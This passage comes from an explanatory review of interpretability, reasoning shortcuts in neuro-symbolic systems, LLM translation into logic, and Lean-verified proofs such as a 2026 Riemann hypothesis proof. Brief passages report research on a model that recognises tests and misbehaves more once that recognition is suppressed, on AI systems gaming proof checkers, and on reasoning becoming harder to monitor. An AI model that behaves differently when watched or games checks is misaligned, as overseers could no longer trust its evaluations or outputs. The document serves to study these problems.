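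A designer can get faithful steps by having a program carry them out, as in the library books example. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes one such method, Faithful CoT, whose steps match the computation by construction. This guarantee doesn't cover the language model's translation of the question into code.

Another remedy is to train models to report on themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change in the prompt would alter their own behaviour. The skill carried over to new kinds of conversation and to planted hints. Training them to give open-ended explanations, which would be more useful, had mixed results.

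Meanwhile, the reasoning steps that models write out may be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, people who want to follow it will have to read the activations.

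### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

Qwen flagged only 65 of the 144 medical hazards (45%) in its written answers, although Basu and colleagues' probe could tell hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly. To try to use what the probe had found, the researchers took the average activations for the hazards the model had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model wrote its answer. They also tried other interventions, some on Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts.

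| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift the activations at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift the activations at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

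The best method corrected 24% of the misses, but only when the researchers made the shift very large. At the standard strength, it corrected five misses and got five previously correct cases wrong, so it did about as well as a shift in a random direction.

The Steerling result is a warning about transparency by design, because a readable layer is useful for correction only if the rest of the computation depends on it. The model exposes named concepts that a person can read and change, much like the checkpoints in Yang's "generative interpretability", but changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Nearly all the concept values were close to zero, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the layer contributed very little to the output.

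The size of the gap in Qwen is less certain than the paper's headline figure. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 points by subtracting 45%, the share of hazards caught, from 98%, a rate of correct rankings, but these percentages measure different things. The program that scored Qwen's answers also searched for fixed keywords and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version raised the share from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed were in Qwen's answers. This correction recovered more than twice as many hazards as the best intervention, which had a net gain of 15. The sparse autoencoder was also weak, because it was trained on only about 63,000 tokens and activated about 1,455 features for each one.

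Other interventions have worked better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes one used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour was 0%, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Shifting a model's general behaviour may be easier than correcting particular medical judgements without changing others.

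Basu and colleagues also suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe to flag doubtful cases for a person. This would make practical use of the network's knowledge, provided the probe works on real patients' messages. Only 12 of those messages in the study were hazards.

### How much of Minsky's claim survives

The claim is false as an absolute statement. Researchers have found a network's representation of Texas as it answered a question about Dallas, replaced it and predicted the new answer. They have also found variables, tags that connect names to places, and a rhyme chosen in advance. Minsky's doubt that researchers would solve the problem easily has held up much better. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, was turning to work that could help with safety within about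 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to build monitors for its deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. Nanda and colleagues had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

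The most productive tools also resemble the remedy Minsky proposed, in which an observer builds a rough model from concepts it already has. The verbalizer is a network that learns to describe another network in ordinary English, and its descriptions are rough and sometimes wrong. It uses the other network's activations, whereas Minsky's "miniature scientists" had only behaviour to work from. Nobody can read the verbalizer's own weights either, so its users have to judge it by how accurate its descriptions have been.

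Nearly all these methods read activations, which show what the weights do with one input, whereas Minsky was writing about the weights themselves. A person who reads the logic program for penguins can see that "not penguin" is its only exception. An interpretability researcher might find the penguin exception in a language model and confirm it by intervention, but still could not rule out another exception in the weights that no prompt has yet activated.

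## Whether the symbols in a hybrid system mean what they say

The symbols in a hybrid system have names, so someone who wants to know why a self-driving car stopped can look up which symbols were on and which rule they triggered, without deciphering activations. Marra and colleagues consider such systems typically "interpretable by design", provided that the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the network uses the symbols with the meanings that people intend. The second condition is hard to meet because the training data determine which pictures switch on the symbol that a programmer has named "red light".

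### A pedestrian labelled as a red light

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network uses the camera picture to set the symbols "red light" and "pedestrian" to true or false, and a rule uses those symbols to choose whether to stop or go. Each training example pairs a picture with the right action but has no labels for the lights or people in it.

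Suppose the network learns to output "red light" for either one and never outputs "pedestrian". The last column of the table shows what happens if someone puts the same network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people.

| In the picture | Network's symbols | Ordinary rule: stop for either | Emergency rule: stop only for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
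| Neither | none | go (right) | go (right) |
| Red light only | red light | stop (right) | go (right) |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop (right) | go (wrong) |
| Both | red light | stop (right) | go (wrong) |

Under the ordinary rule the car is right in all four cases, so test drives would never expose the fault. The ambulance drives on in both cases with a pedestrian, although its rule is correct and the program applies it correctly. This kind of fault is called a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives right answers and follows its rules, but its symbols have meanings that nobody intended. A network that swapped the two symbols would also pass every test under the ordinary rule. In the ambulance, it would stop at a red light with nobody in the road and drive at a pedestrian when there was no red light.

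The shortcut also makes the system's explanations misleading. When the car stops for a person, the record shows that it stopped for a red light, which accurately describes the computation but not what was on the street. Proofs have the same problem. An engineer could prove that the ambulance stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is on, and the proof would be valid even if the network never switched that symbol on.

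Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts don't matter to someone who only wants correct actions under the same rule and in the same conditions. They describe a simulated game in which an agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door. The agent can confuse the two symbols without penalty because it needs both objects, but the mistake may do harm when someone reuses the symbols in another task. Shortcuts therefore don't reduce accuracy on the original task, but they do damage explanation, proof and reuse, which are much of the reason for building a hybrid.

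### Why training leaves the meaning open

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning symbols that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Such assignments exist because of what training rewards. In a system like DeepProbLog, the probability of an answer *y* for a picture *x* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*)

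where the sum runs over every combination of symbols *c* from which the rules give *y*. Only the total counts. In the earlier digit example, two readings contributed 0.28 and 0.12 to a total of 0.40, and any other split of the 0.40 would have scored the same. More examples of the same kind don't help, because each has the same indifference built in.

One can count the meanings that fit. Let *g* be what is really in the scene, α the network's way of turning scenes into symbols, and β the rule that turns symbols into an answer. Then α is a shortcut if it differs from the intended one and

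β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

In the driving example, one combination of symbols leads to "go" and three lead to "stop". The network can represent each of the three "stop" scenes by any of the three "stop" combinations, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If the designer adds a symbol for green lights and lets the car go only on green, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 assignments fit.

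Choosing a different kind of hybrid doesn't reduce this number. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) pointed out that shortcuts also affect networks with a rule penalty or softened logic, because accuracy alone can't distinguish right meanings from wrong ones. All these designs give the same answer once the symbols are certain, so they have the same shortcuts of this kind.

Weaker training signals leave even more room for symbols to mean something other than what was intended. Marra and colleagues imagine a system trained on three images of digits with only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. A network that labels every image 0 satisfies this rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. In the standard task, the training examples include the actual sum, so labeling every image 0 fails whenever the sum is greater than 0.

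### When only one meaning fits

If a rule gives a different answer for every combination of symbols, a system can't take a shortcut by reaching the right answer from the wrong symbols. For example, if A and B are each 0 or 1, the formula 2A + B gives 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each answer identifies A and B. "A or B" gives 1 for three of the four combinations. Most useful rules also give the same answer for several combinations, because there are usually many more combinations than answers.

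More varied training data can make up for a rule that allows several readings of the same inputs. Suppose a network reads digits one at a time and has seen only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, remove the ambiguity. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, which determines 4, and the second then determines 3 and therefore 2.

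The network here reads the digits one at a time, which rules out some shortcuts. If it processed both images together, it could output the digits in the wrong order without changing the sum. The effect is larger for a rule that depends only on whether two binary digits differ. When the network processes the pair together, 16 assignments fit that rule, and 15 of them are shortcuts. When a single network processes each digit separately, only one shortcut is left, which labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

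Full digit addition has no shortcut under separate reading because repeating different digits gives different sums. For example, 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums, but the answer to "do they differ?" is no for both pairs. Marconato and colleagues review a 2023 result that generalizes this condition. If *k* copies of one symbol never give the same answer as *k* copies of another, then the error rate for the symbols is at most of the order of the *k*th root of the error rate for the answers. This bound is weak in practice. With two digits and 1% of sums wrong, the square root is 10%, so the bound allows many misread digits even when nearly all the sums are correct.

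If the count of shortcuts is zero, a system that fits the answers perfectly provably has the intended symbols. The proof assumes unlimited data, pictures with unambiguous contents, and a reasoning part that can't become certain of an answer by mixing combinations that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets the last assumption.

A designer can look for shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces countrss, a program that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as a set of sums that still works when 1 and 2 are swapped. But a reliable count requires knowing which combinations of true concepts occur in the training data, which people seldom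 know outside benchmarks.

### How often networks learn the wrong symbols

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, measured the gap on four-by-four Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits. The systems trained on 300 boards marked valid or invalid, then judged new ones. Two of the four methods had no labelled digits, and the other two had one labelled image of each of the four digits, plus altered copies of those images.

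| Method | Labelled images per digit | Digits right | Boards right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding | none | 31.8% | 75.8% |
| Soft grounding, several candidates | none | 27.1% | 74.5% |
| Prototypes with semantic loss | one | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| Soft-PNet, the new method | one | 98.6% | 89.8% |

Without labels, the systems judged about three-quarters of the boards correctly but named digits little better than chance, which is 25%. A system can judge Sudoku boards correctly while misnaming the digits, because any consistent renaming of the four digits turns a valid board into another valid board. There are 24 ways to name the digits, and one picked at random gets a quarter of them right on average, close to the systems' accuracy. But a system that had only swapped the names would judge every board correctly. These systems got about a quarter of the boards wrong, and their results varied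 widely between runs, so some of their errors must come from poor learning.

Four labels made a large difference, but this was an easy case because handwritten digits look quite different from one another. Even at 98.6% accuracy per digit, about one board in five contains a misread digit if errors are independent.

Nobody has comparable figures for hybrids in everyday use. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur there, although they appear repeatedly in benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks, including the 2024 suite, were designed to provoke shortcuts, so they can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. The suite's creators also tested purely neural systems and called obtaining good concepts "a far-from-solved problem" for both neural and hybrid systems.

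### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies work by making some of the wrong meanings fit the training data less well.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols in the training pictures | Any confusion the labels cover | Expensive; in the worst case people must label every combination |
| Label one or a few examples of each symbol | Most confusions, if similar pictures group together | Fails when a concept has no typical appearance |
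| Add rules | Confusions between symbols that the old rules treated alike | Takes expertise; nobody can add rules to arithmetic |
| Train on a second task with the same symbols | Meanings that fit only one of the tasks | Needs answers for both tasks, and a well-chosen second task |
| Make the system redraw the picture from its symbols | Two things sharing one symbol | Doesn't prevent swaps; impractical for street scenes |
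| Read each object separately | Mixing up the properties of different objects | Needs a reliable way to find the objects |
| Reward the network for using many different symbols | Some merging of symbols | Cheap, but without any guarantee |

Adding a rule can be less effective than it looks. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule to the driving system that red and green lights cannot occur together. If the network correctly identifies the green light in a picture that also shows a pedestrian, it can no longer classify the pedestrian as a red light. But it can still classify every red light as a pedestrian. An ambulance with that fault would make the much safer mistake of waiting at red lights for no reason.

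A network trained on the two sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 can still misread the digits if it is also asked for the products. It can read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 and get both the sum and the product right, because neither depends on the order. Marconato and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that adding the product leaves only the intended reading. They had rejected another second task, asking whether the first digit is larger, because it leaves a different shortcut. Using all three tasks together does leave only the intended reading of the four digits.

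When shortcuts remain, a system can still show which symbols they affect. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, to give the symbols different meanings that all fit the same task. In the driving example, one network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, but all of them would label green lights the same way. Disagreement between the networks marks the symbols that a user shouldn't trust, so people can focus on labelling those. Ordinary hybrids give no such warning and tend to assign very high confidence to badly grounded symbols.

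Renaming the symbols after training, based on what each one responds to, fixes symbols whose meanings were swapped. But it can't fix the network in the first table, which uses one symbol for two things, because a new name won't separate them.

### Concept bottleneck models, leakage and correction

A concept bottleneck model builds the labelling remedy into its design. The network first turns a picture into values for concepts that people have chosen and labelled, such as "hooked beak" or "webbed feet". A second, simpler part, usually a weighted sum, computes the answer from those values alone. A reader can see which concepts raised the score for "eagle" and by how much. The weights come from training, unlike the driving rule.

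The values can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose the model gives "hooked beak" a value of 0.95 for eagles and 0.85 for hawks. A person reads both as "yes", but the second part can use the difference to tell the birds apart. Researchers call this information leakage. The explanation "it has a hooked beak" is then true of the bird but omits the difference the model used. Galván-López and colleagues note that bottleneck models remain prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce.

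The design also lets people correct a concept and get a new answer. Marra and colleagues list such corrections among the ways to bring the model's meanings closer to the user's. In the ambulance, an operator who switched on "pedestrian" would make the vehicle stop. But someone has to notice the error first, and nothing prompts them to look, because the car behaves correctly under the ordinary rule. Leakage can also cause a correct change to produce a wrong answer. If a person sees 0.85 for a hawk's beak and raises it to 1 because the beak is plainly hooked, the model may change its answer to "eagle". In Basu and colleagues' medical experiment, changing the relevant named concepts in Steerling worked no better than changing random ones.

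Because the second part is learned, both it and the concepts can be wrong. Marconato and colleagues use the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd, with training pairs that are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. A model can get all of these right by mapping odd digits to 1 and even digits to 0, then subtracting the second value from the first. Given an even digit followed by an odd one, it outputs −1 instead of 1. Labelling the concepts helps, but a model with accurate concepts may still have learned the wrong rule. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods often failed to meet the conditions for recovering both the concepts and the rule, even with several remedies combined.

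Developers can reduce labelling costs by having a pretrained vision-language model supply the concepts. The bottleneck then inherits that model's mistakes. Marconato and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which such models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts.

### From a sentence to a formula

Even if a hybrid system's symbols are perfect, someone has to write its rules. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to do this in CycL, the logical language of Cyc. According to Scientific American, they gave it a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular day in 2022. The answer "at first amazed the Cyc team" because it looked like proper CycL, but closer reading revealed crucial errors, including one that made the date the thing touching the blue object.

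An error like this is worse than a syntax error because a program will accept the statement and reason from it. The computer scientist Brandon Colelough told the magazine that there is no point in simply joining a language model to a symbolic engine if the result looks right but is "absolutely garbage".

Current models translate some material much better than others. In the translation tests by Bortolotti and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.79 out of 1 on the team's own tasks, 0.96 on logic puzzles and only 0.32 on combinatorial problems from other sources. The puzzles may have been easiest because their creators had generated them from formulas, so the English already followed the logic.

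Averages over many prompts and formats understate the models' best performance. With a detailed description and its best output format, gpt-oss-120b wrote a formula exactly equivalent to the expert's for 16 of the 18 tasks in the team's benchmark. Two smaller models did so for 11 and 10. Most of the smaller models' failures were obvious, because they produced no usable formula on six and seven tasks respectively. gpt-oss-120b made two silent errors, in which the formula was usable but not equivalent to the expert's, and the smaller models made one each.

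These figures probably overstate how well the models translate ordinary requests. The researchers gave them a complete list of symbols with their meanings, so the models never had to identify what the sentence was about, which is the step GPT-3 got wrong with the date. Less detailed descriptions also lowered the average score across models from 0.46 to 0.33, and a user who can supply every detail has already done much of the expert's work. However, the team tested only open-weight models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

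A language model that also invents the symbols has both problems. Marconato and colleagues describe 2025 research on "symbol hallucinations", in which models that write their own concepts and programs score well despite using badly grounded symbols.

Scores of this kind also depend on the expert's formula being correct. Bortolotti and colleagues explain their green-light rule, (green and clear) → forward, as stating that the car "can move forward". But the formula requires the car to move forward whenever the light is green and the road is clear, while "can" only permits it. Someone else might take the sentence to mean that the car may move only under those conditions, and write forward → (green and clear).

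The first formula allows seven combinations of light, road and movement, and the second allows five, four of which the first also allows. The team's measure is twice the number of shared combinations divided by the sum of the two totals, or 8 ÷ 12. So a translation that keeps the car from driving through red lights would score 0.67 against one that doesn't.

### What a guarantee covers

According to Marra and colleagues, a guarantee holds relative to a formal specification. It covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures the requirement and the symbols have their intended meanings. For the ambulance, one can prove that it stops whenever the "pedestrian" symbol is on, but the user wants it to stop whenever there is a person in the road. Someone must therefore also show that a person in the road switches the symbol on. A proof about the rule cannot show this, because the symbol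 depends on cameras, weather and a trained network.

The separation is still useful because it helps people decide what to test. Testing a network takes far fewer labelled pictures than training one, and it would have exposed the first shortcut almost immediately, because a network that never outputs "pedestrian" gets the first labelled picture of a pedestrian wrong. Engineers have to repeat the test when they reuse the symbols somewhere new.

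People can check a formula against cases in much the same way. The green-light rule has only eight cases, and anyone who reads through them will find one in which a car drives through a red light. A rule with twenty symbols has over a million cases. A program can list examples that the rule allows and examples that it forbids, but the user still has to recognise the one that is wrong.

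## Computer-checked mathematics as a case study

If hybrid systems can deliver both new abilities and warranted trust anywhere, they should be able to do so in mathematics. A guarantee about an ambulance depends on a neural network that recognises pedestrians, but no network is needed to connect a mathematical symbol to its meaning, because a prime number is whatever satisfies the definition of one. Someone still has to write the right statement, but a program can then check a complete proof of it.

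### How a network and a proof assistant work together

A proof assistant such as Lean keeps a list of what remains to prove and updates it after each step. This is a slightly simplified proof that the square of an odd number is odd:

```
Step                          What remains to prove
write n as 2k + 1             some m satisfies (2k + 1)² = 2m + 1
take m = 2k² + 2k             (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1
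multiply out both sides       nothing
```

A network can propose each step, and Lean rejects any that break the rules. But Lean would also accept *m* = 2*k*² + *k* in the second line, since the rules allow bad candidates. The mistake shows only when the two sides fail to match. Because a legal step can lead to a dead end, the system has to search.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, searches for proof steps much as AlphaGo searched for moves. Its network takes the remaining goals, suggests steps with a probability for each, and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. The search tries the promising steps in Lean, which returns the new goals. Unlike a move in Go, a step can split one goal into several. For example, a proof that a number is divisible by 6 may show separately that it is divisible by 2 and by 3, and it needs both. AlphaProof scores such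 a position by its harder part, so if the network estimates three more steps for one goal and ten for the other, the position counts as ten.

AlphaProof had few formal problems to practise on, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof trained on each proof that Lean confirmed, which made it more likely to take similar steps in future. For each of the hardest problems, it generated a great many variants and trained on them in the same way before returning to the original.

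More recent systems use general-purpose language models. In August 2026 Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to formalize the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by writing it out in Lean. The agents wrote intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no Lean apart from the one-line goal. The work took eleven days and produced 13 million lines. The same model had failed earlier without a platform to coordinate the agents, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

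### Why a small kernel is enough

Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to know that they are valid. "Multiply out both sides" is a tactic, a small program that turns one instruction into many elementary steps. Lean passes all of these steps to its kernel, a much smaller program that checks each one against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel is correct, every proof it accepts is valid, whether the steps came from a network, a student or a random generator. Faults in the network, the search or the tactics can at worst result in no proof, or in one that the kernel rejects. Length doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a longer proof only applies the same rules more often.

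Users have to trust the kernel, and Lean's kernel had a bug in 2026 that could have made it accept a false proof. The usual protection is to export the proof as plain data and check it with other kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in all of them.

They could still share a flaw if the logic itself were inconsistent. Lean uses a form of type theory, in which every expression has a type and expressions that lead to the classic paradoxes are grammatical errors. Hales offers some reassurance by citing a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, which shows that ordinary set theory can be encoded in a theory of this kind, and that a version of the theory can be encoded in set theory with some extra axioms. A contradiction in Lean's logic would then also be a problem for much of mathematics.

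### The Mathematical Olympiad with and without a formal language

In 2024 AlphaProof and a second DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. They solved four and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including one that only five human contestants solved. But people had translated the problems into formal language for the systems. One solution also took three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

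A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English, reasoned in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit. People marked their work, and no proof assistant checked it. In July 2026, according to AFP, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had achieved perfect scores.

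The 2025 models worked without Lean, but they were also a year newer, so these results aren't a controlled comparison. Formal systems had also improved. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems in 2025 with proofs in Lean. The Lean project's website reports that another system, AxiomProver, solved 8 of 12 problems in the Putnam, a difficult contest for university students. Still, the gold medals of 2025 show that a system doesn't need a formal language to find proofs at this level. The models that won them wrote equations and English sentences, which count as symbols on Minsky's broad list of representations, but no symbolic program guided or corrected them as they worked.

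Olympiad solutions are marked by experts who already know how to solve the problems, but research has no such markers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Three out of several hundred is a low rate, but without formal proofs a reader can't tell in advance which papers are wrong.

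An earlier result from Anthropic was also written in ordinary language first and then confirmed by a formal proof. Someone asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found a lesser result about the Riemann zeta function, wrote it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two mathematicians examined the argument while Claude and another member of staff produced a version in Lean.

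### The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and gives another. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that wherever the function equals zero, apart from the well-understood cases −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes in a range can differ from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, about 130 fewer than the estimate. The conjecture implies that the error at that point can't exceed about 550, and that this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the range.

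Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic as a mathematician, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and made it public on 20 November 2026. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to the Riemann zeta function. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge wrote that he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which "Claude began to leave me in awe".

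His example concerns a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the hypothesis, in which functions take the place of whole numbers. The method relies on multiplicity, which measures how strongly a function vanishes at a point. Finding multiplicity involves something like differentiation, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. Claude suggested using about √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*.

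Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only Lean code because written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code had 17 million lines, compared with 2.5 million in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics that more than 700 people have built since 2017.

Observers disagree about how much the human guidance mattered. Marcus thinks that current AI could not have found the proof alone. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge's success came partly from skill with AI systems and partly from better models and more computation, but can't tell how much each contributed.

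### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. Mathematicians could use them to test the released proof, which none of them could read. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed on all four questions.

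**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. No program can tell that a statement like this isn't what its author meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read this, here put into words:

```
For every complex number s:
   if   zeta(s) = 0
   and  s is not −2, −4, −6, …
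   and  s is not 1
   then the real part of s is 1/2
```

Without the second condition, the statement would be false, since zeta(−2) = 0. The statement excludes 1 as a precaution, because the zeta function has no finite value there and Lean has to assign it one. The definition of the zeta function was already in Mathlib, which experts review. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported it the year before, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit the proof.

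The statements about Dirichlet L-functions did come with the release, so they needed a fresh reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of the three statements, a "less than" sign excludes zeros whose real part is 0, and the statement would be false with "less than or equal to".

This question was unusually easy to answer because the statement was short and used an established vocabulary. Buzzard contrasts this case with the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalized in a library written by AI. That theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that rushing to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

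**Does the code compile?** When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the work until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores. The Riemann proof was bigger, with 175,187 files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all of them compiled without errors on the day of the release. Dozens of other people then compiled the code and got an identical exported proof.

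**Does the code prove that statement?** A library this large could contain a theorem with the right name that relies on a subtly altered definition. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file stating the theorem using only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the one Alpöge's library proves, and both showed that the statements match. A library could also add the conclusion as an axiom instead of proving it, but Sutherland found that this proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

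**Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?** This was possible, because AI systems sometimes learn to satisfy a checker instead of doing the task. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown that a fault in how Lean cut up strings of text let it mark a nonsensical proof as correct. The fault was outside the kernel, but it affected version 4.33.1, in which the Riemann proof compiles, so successful compilation alone could not rule out an exploit.

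Several kernels, written independently in different languages, accepted the exported proof. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Con-leche has a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is consistent. Because the export is plain data, malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with these checks. Five files exceeded one checker's step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it, and an older copy of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one of the proof's constructions.

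The proof is therefore as well verified as any in mathematics. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic later rewrote it with Claude in about 300,000 lines, less than 2% of the original length.

### A correct proof that nobody yet understood

McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, a few days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A reader of the proof about odd numbers can see why it works, because squaring 2*k* + 1 produces two even terms and a 1. Nobody could yet explain the result about the zeta function in a similar way. Each line of the Lean code has an exact meaning, as each statement in Cyc did, but this had not brought people closer to understanding the proof as a whole.

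Mathematicians had already verified one proof before understanding it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he had lingering doubts about it. According to slides from the Lean (2026) project, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it. But Scholze had written that proof himself and could explain its purpose, while the Riemann proof had no human author who could do so.

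Unlike Alpöge's proof, which held up despite being unreadable, a second proof of the same hypothesis was readable but failed. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted this 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems. About ninety people and their software agents then translated the draft into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

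Terence Tao had anticipated the problem in his lecture *Mathematics in the Age of AI* at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer. He expected proofs to become abundant while mathematical institutions still operated as if they were scarce. He argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which covers explaining a proof, refereeing it, publishing it and finally giving the result "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considered this last stage the most valuable.

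Efforts to understand and explain the Riemann proof began at once. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein published a 265-page explanation, which Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote at his direction, and then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account with Claude and marked the steps that are still taken on trust. Tao had called AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

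Lean's kernel certifies only the formal proof, so these English accounts can contain errors that the Lean code doesn't. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one in OpenAI's announced work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. People therefore need to check the explanations of the Riemann proof, although they no longer need to check the theorem itself.

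### Whether a proof has to give insight

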